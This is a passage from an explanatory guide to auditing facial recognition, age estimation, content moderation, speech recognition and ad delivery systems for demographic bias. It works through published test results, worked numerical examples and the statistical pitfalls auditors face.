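- All the volunteers' photographs date from 2022, while a custody photograph may be many years older than the image police are searching with.
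- The real database is about 100 times as large, so each search has more chances to find a lookalike. If comparisons were independent and the mix of faces stayed the same, a false positive rate of 0.1% against 180,000 photographs would become about 10% against 19 million.

NPL notes that the threshold may need to be adjusted for image quality. According to the Home Office's summary, the software found the true match in over 99% of searches at the setting police used. In NPL's overall results, the software reaches 99% only at thresholds of 0.8 or below, where false positive rates differ widely between demographic groups. The Home Office has since bought replacement software.

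### Who a false match harms

In a police search, a false match usually harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the photograph. NPL therefore also counted the wrong people that the software returned by their own demographic group.

That count depends on whose faces police search for, since most wrong matches belong to the same group as the person in the photograph. NPL recalculated the results for three mixes of searched faces. The table gives each group's share of the highest-scoring wrong matches at a threshold of 0.7.

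| Mix of searched faces | Searches that return someone | Asian women | Asian men | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 34% | 20% | 19% | 37% | 12% | 8% | 4% |
| As in the census | 15% | 17% | 15% | 15% | 5% | 33% | 16% |
| As in police arrests | 13% | 4% | 27% | 9% | 16% | 14% | 29% |

Because the test database held about the same number of photographs from each group, these shares also give the relative risk per photograph. When the searched faces were split equally among the groups, a Black woman's photograph was about nine times as likely as a white man's to come up as a wrong match. When the searched faces followed the mix of people arrested, a white man's photograph was about three times as likely as a Black woman's to be wrongly matched, because police arrest far more white men than Black women. NPL concludes that the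 mix of searched faces can matter more than the software's bias.

The gaps remain in the arrest mix. Black women made up 1% of the people arrested but 9% of the wrong matches. Asian men made up 7% of arrests and 27% of wrong matches, while white men made up 69% and 29%. The equal-groups row is better for comparing software, and the row closest to actual searches is better for estimating who gets hurt. The arrest mix only approximates actual searches, since police may search for a different mix of people than they arrest.

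A missed match usually benefits the person police are looking for and harms the victim of the crime. But police also use these searches to identify missing and dead people. At a threshold of 0.9, the software would miss a match more often when the missing person was Black.

NPL tested the software but not the staff who check its results, so the test can't show how many false matches lead to an investigation. Staff probably remove many of them, but perhaps fewer than one would hope, because the faces that pass a high threshold are the ones the software scores as most similar, and staff may also find them hard to tell apart.

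### Face matching: NIST's current tests

Platforms more often make one-to-one comparisons, such as matching a selfie to an identity document, than one-to-many searches. NIST tests algorithms that companies submit for both tasks. For one-to-one matching, it sets each algorithm's threshold to give 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall, then calculates the false match rate separately for combinations of five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that gaps between groups remained in the September 2026 results.

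For searches, NIST uses a database of about 728,000 border photographs of some 350,000 adults. The demographic groups in it differ greatly in size, which is typical of real databases but complicates comparisons. In one NIST example, updated in December 2025, the false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women, and about 19 times as high for West African women, as it was for Eastern European women.

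Group size explains part of the difference in search results. The database contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If a false match is equally likely with any member of a person's own group, East Asian women had 3.4 times as many chances of one as Eastern European women, so their 200-fold gap in searches falls to about 60-fold per comparison. West African women had only 0.38 times as many chances, so their 19-fold gap rises to about 50-fold. The software was about equally bad at telling East Asian women apart and telling West African women apart, although the gap in search results was ten times as large for East Asian women.

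This correction is rough. NIST warns that some search algorithms do not work as a series of separate comparisons, so auditors have to test them directly on a database like the one in use.

NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity and chooses countries with little recent migration from other continents. That gives fairly clear groups, but it leaves out people such as Black Americans and British Asians, who make up a large share of many platforms' users.

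### Age checks

Some laws now require websites to keep children out of certain services, which NIST notes can include social media chat rooms. Websites can comply by using software that estimates a person's age from their face. Since estimates can be several years off, services often use a *challenge age* above the legal limit. With a limit of 18 and a challenge age of 25, anyone the software estimates to be 25 or older gets in, and everyone else has to prove their age another way. A false positive is a child who gets in, and a false negative is an adult who has to show more evidence.

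Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, tested such software on about eleven million official photographs, and NIST has added new algorithms since. In the August 2025 edition, these were the shares of 17-year-olds that four products judged to be 25 or older:

| | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, Eastern Europe |
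|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 7% | 1.3% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Yoti | 11% | 12% | 5% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| Innovatrics | 17% | 1.4% | 2% | 2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Neurotechnology | 8% | 26% | 14% | 12% | 37% | 6% |

Most products wrongly passed more girls than boys, but Neurotechnology's did worst on East Asian boys. An auditor therefore cannot check one disadvantaged group in place of all the others. The figures for East African girls are uncertain by 2 to 4 percentage points.

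Yoti supplies age checks to platforms including Instagram. Its software shows what the choice of challenge age does:

| Challenge age | Children aged 13–17 let in | Adults aged 18–71 sent to another check |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| 25 | 1.6% | 9.2% |
| 28 | 0.4% | 15.2% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 21.6% |

In both columns, Hanaoka and colleagues gave equal weight to each sex and to each of six regions of birth. They gave the younger children less weight and every adult age the same weight.

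Software that sends fewer adults to another check is not always more accurate. With a challenge age of 25, software that estimated every age perfectly would still send everyone aged 18 to 24 to another check, which is 7 of the 54 adult ages, or 13%. Yoti's rate is lower, at 9.2%, because the software overestimates many young adults' ages. An auditor comparing groups should therefore work out the rate perfect software would produce before calling a lower rate better service.

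The age mix of the test set matters even more. Yoti's software wrongly passed 1.0% of 14-year-olds and 6.7% of 17-year-olds, averaged across sexes and regions. Suppose 80% of one group's test photographs show 17-year-olds and 20% show 14-year-olds, and another group's proportions are the reverse. The measured rates are 5.6% and 2.1%, although the error rates at each age are the same for both groups. The auditor should compare people of the same age, or give each group the same age weights.

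These tests use visa, arrest and other official photographs, while a platform's users send selfies. Among people aged 18 to 24, Yoti's age estimates were off by an average of 2.4 years on arrest photographs and 4.3 years on border photographs. According to NIST, the border photographs were taken by webcam, often at an angle or in poor light, and the eyes are only 38 pixels apart on average.

The tests also leave out repeated attempts and make-up. If a 17-year-old girl has a 12% chance of getting in each time, three independent attempts would give her a 32% chance of getting in at least once. Her attempts would not be fully independent, because they all show the same face, but a platform that allows retries would probably have more errors than NIST measured with single photographs.

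Average errors and gaps between groups fell among the newest algorithms in NIST's May 2026 results, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. One new product, Entrust's Onfido, had false negative rates of 6.0% for women and 12.8% for men. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST age estimation results* that algorithms still rank differently depending on the demographic group, image resolution and threshold.

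### When the true answers are wrong

NPL knew whose face was in every photograph. For a post, an auditor usually relies on reviewers, who can share a system's mistakes.

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that models trained on widely used sets of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. When the researchers told reviewers which dialect a tweet was probably in, the reviewers were significantly less likely to label it offensive. The models had therefore learned some of the reviewers' misreadings of the dialect.

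Suppose a filter screens 1,000 posts from each of two groups, and in each group 900 posts are truly harmless and 100 truly break the rules. The filter catches 80 of the 100 in both groups. Reviewers label group A's posts correctly, but wrongly mark 100 of group B's harmless posts as violations because they misread its slang. What the audit finds depends on whether the filter makes the same mistake:

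| | Group A | Group B, filter doesn't share the mistake | Group B, filter shares the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| True false positive rate | 45/900 = 5% | 45/900 = 5% | 130/900 = 14.4% |
| Measured false positive rate | 45/900 = 5% | 40/800 = 5% | 40/800 = 5% |
| True false negative rate | 20/100 = 20% | 20/100 = 20% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Measured false negative rate | 20/100 = 20% | 115/200 = 57.5% | 30/200 = 15% |

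In the middle column, the filter treats the groups equally. It flags 5 of the 100 mislabelled posts and passes the other 95, which the audit counts as missed violations, so the filter looks far too lenient towards group B. If the platform responds by tightening the filter, it will remove more of group B's harmless posts.

In the last column, the filter flags 90 of the 100 mislabelled posts, perhaps because the same reviewers labelled its training data. Group B's harmless posts are almost three times as likely to be removed as group A's. But the audit finds equal false positive rates and a lower false negative rate for group B, so the filter appears to work slightly better for group B even though it discriminates against that group.

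Many auditors save time by rechecking only the cases where the system and the labels disagree. This works in the middle column, where nearly all the mislabelled posts are disagreements. In the last column, the filter agrees with the reviewers on 90 of the 100 wrong labels, so rechecking disagreements corrects only ten. The measured false positive rate becomes 4.9% and the false negative rate falls to 10.5%, which leaves the corrected audit further from the true rates than the original.

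A better method is to have people who know the dialect judge a random sample from each of the four cells, in each group, without seeing the first label or the filter's decision. In the last column, 170 of group B's posts are both flagged and labelled as violations. If the new reviewers judge 34 of these and find 18 harmless, the auditor can estimate that 90 of the 170 are harmless. Adding these to the 40 known wrong flags gives 130 out of 900, which is the true rate.

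Even careful reviewers may disagree. Subasi and Chudziak cite work by Bui and colleagues (2025) in which people from different cultures disagreed about what counts as hateful. When reviewers disagree, the auditor can calculate error rates using each side's labels and report whether the gap between groups appears in both cases.

Subasi and Chudziak treated the existing labels in their video audit as correct, so the audit couldn't detect this kind of bias. But they found a problem that an auditor can measure without labels. The system reads only the first 64 word pieces (fragments into which software splits text) of each video's speech and on-screen writing. Its software splits Vietnamese into more pieces than English, so the system read 57% of the text in the typical Vietnamese video and 76% in the typical English one. They did not test whether a higher limit would change any decisions, and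 the difference in wrong flags between the two languages was too small to distinguish from chance. Still, a platform can fix a reading limit much more easily than it can retrain a filter.

Their paper also summarises an audit by Hartmann and colleagues (2025) of five commercial moderation services. The services removed too much content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people and left up too much harmful content about some other groups. Labels matter here too, because posts in which members of a group discuss abuse against them can contain the same words as the abuse, and a hurried reviewer may confuse the two.

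### Speech and its transcripts

Speech recognition audits use a human transcript as ground truth. The standard measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) ÷ words in the human transcript

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, which suggests that it came from how the systems handled sound rather than vocabulary or grammar. The companies have since replaced these systems, so the audit is now more useful for its method than for its figures.

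The identical phrases also protect against a weakness in the measure, which is that it depends on how transcribers write down what they hear. Suppose a speaker says "he been working there" and the transcriber changes this to "he has been working there". A system that writes exactly what the speaker said has left out one word of five, an error rate of 20%, while a system that adds "has" has an error rate of zero. If transcribers correct one dialect more than another, the audit will give systems that transcribe that dialect accurately higher error rates than systems that rewrite it. Auditors should use transcribers who know the dialect and give them a written rule for such cases. They should also have two of them transcribe a sample of each group's recordings, to see whether they disagree more often for one group.

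### Proxy outcomes

Sometimes nobody has recorded the outcome that matters, so the auditor uses a *proxy*, a related outcome that is easier to measure. Even a perfectly recorded proxy can hide a gap in error rates if its relationship to the real outcome differs between groups.

In a well-known case, an algorithm chose which patients US health systems should offer extra care, using each patient's predicted medical costs as a proxy for how ill they were. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But at the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker, because the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to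 46.5%.

An audit that used spending as a proxy for illness would have missed the problem. Suppose two groups each have 200 seriously ill patients. Spending is high for 180 of them in the first group and 120 in the second, where more people struggle to get appointments. Software that predicts high spending perfectly has a false negative rate of zero in both groups when the audit measures it against spending. But it misses 10% of the seriously ill patients in the first group and 40% in the second.

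The data in the COMPAS dispute have a similar weakness, because they record new arrests rather than new crimes. If police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, some of the measured difference in base rates comes from policing.

Platforms usually measure harm by counting complaints. Suppose a filter misses 100 threats against each of two groups. Members of the first group report 60 of them, while members of the second report 20 because they expect nothing to happen. A platform that counts only reported threats will conclude that it fails the first group three times as often. To estimate the true numbers, the auditor can have reviewers look for threats in a random sample of messages sent to each group, whether or not anyone complained.

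## Measuring who a platform's ads reach

When an employer targets a job ad on a social network at every adult in a city, the budget usually covers only a small share of them, and the platform's software picks who sees the ad. If the software favours some groups beyond what the advertiser asked for, the ad has *delivery skew*, and people in other groups are less likely to learn of the job.

An auditor could measure skew the same way as coverage, by dividing the number of people in each group who saw the ad by the number who could have seen it, if both numbers were available. The platform reports the first number to the advertiser, at least for some attributes, but an outsider can't see how many members of each group were online and eligible while the ad ran. Suppose an ad reaches 600 men and 400 women. If 60% of the eligible users online during that time were men, the platform reached both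 groups at the same rate. If half were men, a man was 1.5 times as likely as a woman to see the ad.

Even an auditor who had the denominator might blame the wrong cause for unequal reach. Advertisers compete for users' attention, and some groups cost more to reach. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) describes a study by Lambrecht and Tucker in which ads for science and technology careers reached more men than women because women were more expensive to reach.

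### Paired ads

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) avoided both problems in *Discrimination through Optimization* by running two ads at the same time, targeting the same audience, and comparing who saw each one. Who was online and what other advertisers were paying affected both ads alike, so any difference in who saw them had to come from how the platform treated the ads.

Suppose an ad for lorry drivers reaches 600 men and 400 women, and an ad for nursery staff, run at the same time, reaches 300 men and 700 women. The numbers of men and women online, M and W, are unknown.

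- Lorry ad: men's rate ÷ women's rate = (600 ÷ M) ÷ (400 ÷ W) = 1.5 × W/M
- Nursery ad: men's rate ÷ women's rate = (300 ÷ M) ÷ (700 ÷ W) = 0.43 × W/M

Dividing the first by the second cancels W/M and leaves 3.5. Men's chance of seeing the ad, relative to women's, was therefore 3.5 times as high for the lorry ad as for the nursery ad, whatever the missing denominators were. Auditors usually report the simpler difference in shares, here 60% − 30% = 30 percentage points.

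The method measures only relative skew, so the difference would be zero if the platform steered both ads towards men by the same amount. A gap also doesn't show which ad the platform skewed. Ali and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing an ad expected to skew with a more neutral one, such as an ad for hip-hop with an ad for music in general.

Auditors use voter rolls to determine the race of the people who see an ad. Meta lets advertisers upload a list of names and addresses, which it matches to accounts. Its reports give recipients' location but not their race. An auditor can therefore upload only Black voters from one set of areas and only white voters from another, so that anyone who sees the ad in the first set must be Black. Repeating the test with the areas swapped guards against mistaking differences between the places for differences by race.

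Ali and colleagues gave their ads for lumber jobs, supermarket cashiers and taxi companies the same target audience, but the ads reached very different groups. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for the lumber ads, 85% female for the cashier ads, and 75% Black for the taxi ads. An ad for bodybuilding reached an audience that was more than 80% male.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested whether differences in qualifications explain why platforms skew the delivery of job ads by sex in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*. They paired jobs that need similar qualifications but have different workforces, such as delivery driving for Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and for Instacart, where women are much more common. Facebook still skewed the ads toward the sex more common in each existing workforce, so qualifications could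 not explain the gap. The same test found no skew on LinkedIn, which suggests that such skew is avoidable.

### When the auditor has to guess race

Only a few US states publish voter rolls that list race. Elsewhere an auditor can build the audience from estimates of race, for instance with BISG, which uses surname and address. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, proved that under their assumptions using such estimates never makes skew appear where there is none, but always makes real skew look smaller.

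Suppose the platform shows one ad to 35 Black and 65 white users and a neutral ad to 50 of each, so the Black share of the two audiences differs by 15 percentage points. Suppose also that the auditor has mislabelled the race of 20% of each group.

| | True Black recipients | True white recipients | Recipients labelled Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ad | 35 | 65 | 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 65 = 41 |
| Neutral ad | 50 | 50 | 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 50 = 50 |

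The measured gap is 9 points because the errors multiply the true gap of 15 points by 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6. The same shrinkage affects sorting by most likely race. It can also cause a test to miss a real skew. The usual test divides the gap by its standard error, a measure of how much the gap varies by chance, and counts a result above about 1.6 as skew. With 100 recipients per ad, the true gap gives a result of 2.1, which counts as skew, while the measured gap gives 1.3, which does not.

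In a North Carolina sample, half of the people to whom BISG gave a probability above 0.5 of being Black were not Black. In simulations with those error rates and an audience of 10,000, an auditor who ignored the errors missed true gaps of about 4 to 13 points. Larger audiences and a stricter probability cutoff each narrowed that range, but a cutoff excludes people whose names are weak evidence of their race.

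The corrections for individual records, such as BIRDiE, don't work here because the platform reports only totals. Imana and colleagues use the totals themselves:

1. Estimate the mislabelling rates on a voter roll that lists race.
2. Write the first ad's delivery rates as R × S for the disadvantaged group and R × (2 − S) for the other, where R is the average rate and S measures the skew.
3. Find the R and S that would produce the reported totals.
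4. Use them to work out how many recipients in each labelled group truly belong to the other, move those people across, and repeat the test.

In the example, suppose the audience has 1,000 people labelled Black and 1,000 labelled white, with 800 of the labels in each group correct. If b and w are the true delivery rates for Black and white people, then 800b + 200w = 41 and 200b + 800w = 59. The solution is b = 3.5% and w = 6.5%, so R is 5% and S is 0.7. The 1,000 Black members of the audience therefore received 35 of the first ad's 100 deliveries, which is the true figure.

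This recovers the size of the gap, but the corrected test overstates the gap's statistical significance. Dividing the measured gap by 0.6 enlarges chance fluctuations as much as real skew, yet Imana and colleagues put the corrected counts into the standard test as if they had observed them. If the auditor corrects both ads this way, the standard error should also grow by a factor of 1.67, which brings the score back to 1.3. Imana and colleagues leave this uncertainty to future work and have tested the method only in simulation. An auditor can use the correction to estimate how large a gap is, but needs more recipients to show that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

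The correction also assumes that the platform's software responds to people's actual race, or to behaviour closely tied to it. If delivery depends on neighbourhood instead, the correction will exaggerate the gap, because BISG also uses neighbourhood and its labels already capture much of the skew.

### A state agency's Google ads

Most advertisers can't run experiments with voter rolls and have to rely on the platform's own demographic labels. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency that was using Google Search ads to promote a website for small business owners. Women were underrepresented among business owners in the state, and the agency wanted its ads to reach men and women equally, in line with the state's population.

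Google labels each user male, female or unknown. Corpus and Koenecke measured skew as the male share of impressions (times the ad appeared) among users labelled male or female. Over 31 weeks in 2024, men received 55.0% of these impressions in a campaign set to maximise clicks. They received 48.6% in a second campaign, which aimed for further clicks within the website. Users labelled male clicked on the ad more often in the first campaign, which could explain why the software showed it to them more, but the researchers could not establish the cause without paired ads.

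Both figures exclude "unknown" users, and the paper does not state how many there were. If they received more than about 9% of all impressions in the first campaign, and all of them were women, men's true share would be below half. If they received 20%, men's true share could be from 44% to 64%. Corpus and Koenecke instead simulated plausible mixes, such as an even split or the 58% male share that one marketing firm estimates for Google's users. Their conclusions mostly held, but every mix assumed that unknown users were either men or women.

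Unknown users probably differ from the rest. Google may have little data on people who use the internet less, and they tend to be poorer. Non-binary users are also more likely to lack a label. An audit that drops unknown users measures skew only among people Google has classified. If an advertiser targets "male" and "female" separately, its ads stop reaching unknown users, and the skew figure doesn't reflect this. A public service that advertises this way will miss some of the people it is meant to reach.

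The usual remedy for skew is a *budget split*, in which the advertiser runs a separate campaign for each group to control how much it spends on each. Google does not let advertisers target users of unknown gender alone, but it lets them target "male and unknown" or "female and unknown". For six weeks in early 2025, the researchers alternated between running a female campaign beside a male-and-unknown campaign and running a male campaign beside a female-and-unknown campaign. They gave each campaign in a pair half the budget.

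| Men's share of impressions among users labelled male or female | Original campaign | Campaigns that included unknown users | Campaigns for one sex only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to maximise clicks | 55.0% | 54.7% | 52.2% |
| Set to maximise use of the website | 48.6% | 49.4% | 52.6% |

Corpus and Koenecke describe the version with unknown users as a useful middle ground, because it costs less than targeting one sex at a time and excludes nobody. It brought spending closer to parity, with men's share falling from 56.3% to 53.2% in the first campaign. But men's share of impressions changed only slightly, well within the margin of error. At the original campaign's scale, that change would mean reaching about 400 more women, compared with over 4,000 from the one-sex campaigns. The original and split campaigns also ran in different months, so some of the differences could be seasonal.

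Equal budgets bought more impressions among men than among women because women cost more to reach. In the one-sex campaigns set to maximise clicks, men received 49.9% of the spending and 52.2% of the impressions, so an impression for a woman cost about 10% more. If prices had stayed the same, the agency would have needed to spend roughly 52% of the budget on women to balance the impressions. The researchers recommend adjusting budgets as costs change.

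### Meta's Variance Reduction System

US platforms bar advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by sex or race, so advertisers can't split budgets for these ads by group, and any correction has to come from the platform. The US government sued Meta over its housing ads on 21 June 2022, and a court approved a settlement six days later, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. The settlement required Meta to reduce racial and other disparities in who sees housing ads. Meta reported in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (9 January 2023) that its Variance Reduction System was running for US housing ads and that it would extend the system to job and credit ads during the year.

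The system works through the auction that Meta holds whenever it has room to show someone an ad. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, set out the score that decides the winner:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to take the action the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Once an ad is running, the Variance Reduction System repeatedly compares the demographics of the people who have seen it with a target mix, and raises or lowers the bid for each user to close the gap. The model that adjusts the bids uses the latest measurement of the gap and a numerical summary of Meta's data on the user. It doesn't receive individuals' sex or race.

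The denominator is the ad's eligible audience, the users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. Each user is weighted by the number of ads they saw. Suppose the audience has 1,000 Black users who each saw 200 ads that month and 1,000 white users who each saw 300. The target is then 40% Black and 60% white, although the groups are the same size.

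Meta measures the gap with a metric it calls *variance*, which differs from statistical variance. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's target share and its actual share. If two groups have target shares of 40% and 60% and actual shares of 30% and 70%, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10%. A small group can receive none of an ad's impressions without the variance exceeding a 10% limit. If Hispanic users make up 8% of the target and receive no impressions, while every other group receives its share or more, the variance is 8%.

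### The compliance results

Under the settlement, set percentages of housing ads must have a variance of at most 10% or 5%. An outside reviewer checks the results every four months. These are the required and actual percentages for May to August 2024, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024):

| | Ads with 300 or more impressions: required | Actual | Ads with over 1,000 impressions: required | Actual |
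|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target. However, Meta proposed and pays the reviewer, Guidehouse, which worked from totals Meta supplied. Guidehouse recalculated the percentages and got exactly the same results, but that mostly confirms the arithmetic. Guidehouse also tested the calculation on made-up data. The calculation leaves out some impressions, such as those of users whose sex or area Meta does not know, but Guidehouse concluded that the omissions were too small to change the outcome.

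Mislabelled race is a larger concern. Meta estimates race with BISG and assigns a person to a group when the estimated probability reaches 50%. If there were two groups and 20% of each were mislabelled, an ad with a true variance of 15% would have a measured variance of 9% and pass the 10% limit. Guidehouse found that the results were sensitive to the 50% cutoff but accepted it as standard practice.

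The targets themselves also have gaps, which Imana and colleagues describe:

- They count impressions instead of people. Showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would give a perfect score.
- They count every ad equally, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% had 79% of the impressions. If housing ads are similar, Meta could meet its 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The researchers do not show that it does this.
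- They allow *levelling down*, in which the platform closes a gap by showing the ad to fewer people in the better-served group.

### What the correction costs

To measure the system's effect, Imana and colleagues adapted the paired-ads method. They ran two copies of the same ad for 24 hours, with a $20 budget each, and declared one a housing ad, which switched the system on. They used six ads for products and services such as golf, hair care and college courses, because leaving a real housing ad undeclared would break Meta's rules. They showed the copies to separate audiences drawn from North Carolina's voter roll so that the copies would not compete with each other. They ran 36 pairs, half to study race and half to study sex.

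Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, the variance was below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. These figures somewhat overstate the system's effect. The researchers couldn't see Meta's target mix, so they estimated it by averaging the ads that ran with the system on, and ads tend to be close to their own average. The hair care ad gives clearer evidence, since Black users received 60% to 65% of its impressions when it ran normally and 43% to 44% when it ran as a housing ad.

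When the researchers declared the same ad as a job or credit ad, Black users still received 55% to 60% of the impressions. Meta's voluntary extension therefore seems much weaker than the version the settlement requires, although this comparison is based on one ad.

Across the 36 pairs, Meta's system reduced the number of people reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12.0%. In four of the six comparisons for the hair care ad, the audience became more balanced, but the ad reached fewer people in both groups. Advertisers pay the extra cost, and Meta doesn't tell them how the system changed their bids.

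The researchers also tried splitting the budget, spending $5 on each combination of race and sex. The split generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same $20. Corpus and Koenecke found that splitting raised costs, but they compared it with an ordinary campaign that made no attempt at balance, so a split can still be cheaper than Meta's method.

### Whether the system still runs

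*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) described the system as in use in July 2025. The Justice Department had announced that court oversight would last through 27 June 2026. The latest compliance review on its case page is from October 2024, with an update that December, but the department last updated the page in January 2025.

It is unclear whether Meta kept the system running after the oversight period. Advertisers still had to declare housing, job and financial ads in September 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies. But those declarations also trigger limits on targeting, so Meta could have kept the rule without the system. An outsider could check by repeating the paired test. If an ad that normally skews towards one group still does so when declared as a housing ad, the system is probably off or much weaker.

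## Small groups and chance differences

An auditor sees only a sample of each group's cases, and a different sample would give slightly different rates. The fewer the cases, the more the rates vary. Auditors who ignore this can mistake a chance difference for a real gap, or conclude that no gap exists when they have examined too few cases to detect one.

### Intervals for a rate and for a gap

Suppose a filter wrongly flags 20 of 200 harmless posts from a small group and 50 of 1,000 from a large one, so the false positive rates are 10% and 5%. The *standard error* is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one:

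standard error of a rate = √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of cases)

That gives 2.1 points for the small group and 0.7 for the large one. A *95% confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate, so the interval is 5.8% to 14.2% for the small group and 3.6% to 6.4% for the large one. If the auditor repeated the audit many times with new samples, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate.

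Although these two intervals overlap, the gap is *statistically significant* at the 5% level, because its own interval excludes zero. The gap's standard error is √(2.1² + 0.7²) = 2.2 points, so that interval runs from 0.6 to 9.4 points. The true gap could therefore be trivial or almost twice the measured one.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the small group, so judging a million posts from the large group would barely narrow the interval, to between 0.8 and 9.2 points. Judging 600 posts from each group, the same total as before, would narrow it to between 2.0 and 8.0 points.

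### Many trials of the same person

These formulas assume that cases are independent, which is not true when one person supplies several. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a test of software that compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alerts police to possible matches. NPL used 2022 video of the 401 volunteers from its police face-search test, who each walked past police cameras in London or Cardiff about ten times. To count false alerts, it compared their faces with about 180,000 custody photographs of other people. The last three columns show the average share of each group's walks that set off a false alert.

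| Threshold | Volunteers with a false alert | False alerts | Black | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 27 | 48 | 3.52% | 0.71% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 10 | 21 | 1.71% | 0.20% | 0% |
| 55 | 3 | 7 | 0.54% | 0.10% | 0% |
| 60 | 1 | 2 | 0.18% | 0% | 0% |
| 63 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a threshold of 55, one Black woman set off five of the seven false alerts, and a Black man and an Asian man set off one each. Black volunteers therefore set off six false alerts in about 1,110 walks, while white volunteers set off none in about 1,680. If every walk were independent, this would be strong evidence of a gap, since all six would fall to Black volunteers by chance only about 0.4% of the time. But five of the six may have happened because one woman looks like someone on the watchlist.

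NPL accounted for repeated walks by the same volunteer by calculating each volunteer's false alert rate, averaging the rates within each group, and basing the standard error on how much the rates varied between volunteers. For Black women, the standard error was 0.83 percentage points, while treating the walks as independent would have given 0.37. The 60 Black women made about 600 walks, which gave about as much information as 120 independent walks. For the same reason, an auditor of a moderation filter learns more from a given number of posts when they come from more users.

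### When nobody has an error

If a sample from a group contains no errors, the standard error formula gives zero, as if the auditor were certain of the rate. The *rule of three* instead gives an upper limit. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. An auditor who sees no errors can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ n.

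At thresholds of 61 and above, none of the 111 Black volunteers had a false alert. By the rule of three, up to about 2.7% of Black people could still have at least one false alert over ten such walks. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher takes about 3,000 people without an error.

NPL reduced this problem by testing with a much longer watchlist than police use. If false alerts fall in proportion to the list's length, as NPL assumes, a rate of 1% against 180,000 photographs corresponds to 0.1% against 18,000. Ruling out a 1% rate takes only 300 people, but the test had 111 Black volunteers. Results at lower thresholds are somewhat reassuring, because raising the threshold by 3.5 roughly halved the false alert rate. This suggests that the false alert rate for Black people at a threshold of 63 is nearer 0.1% than 2.7%, even against the full list.

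### Failing to find a difference

NPL called the software equitable at a threshold of 55 because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. At 50 the differences were significant, and NPL called the software not equitable for a watchlist of 18,000, though still equitable for one of 1,800.

The study did not treat every difference as unfair, because chance produces small differences even when a system treats everyone alike, so nobody can require identical rates. It first checked whether a difference was statistically significant, then whether it mattered to the people affected. For the second check, it used police guidance that false alerts should affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 people who pass the cameras. With a threshold of 50 and a watchlist of 18,000, it expected a false alert rate of about 1 in 370 for Black women.

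This procedure guards against overreacting to chance, but it treats a lack of evidence as a pass, so a smaller test is more likely to find a system equitable. At a threshold of 55, the test could hardly have produced a significant result. When one person accounts for all of a group's errors, the standard error equals the group's rate, and significance requires a gap of about two standard errors. NPL noted that there were too few alerts to reveal a difference. If NPL had tested three times as many people and found the same pattern, the gap between Black and white volunteers would have been about twice its standard error, enough to count as significant.

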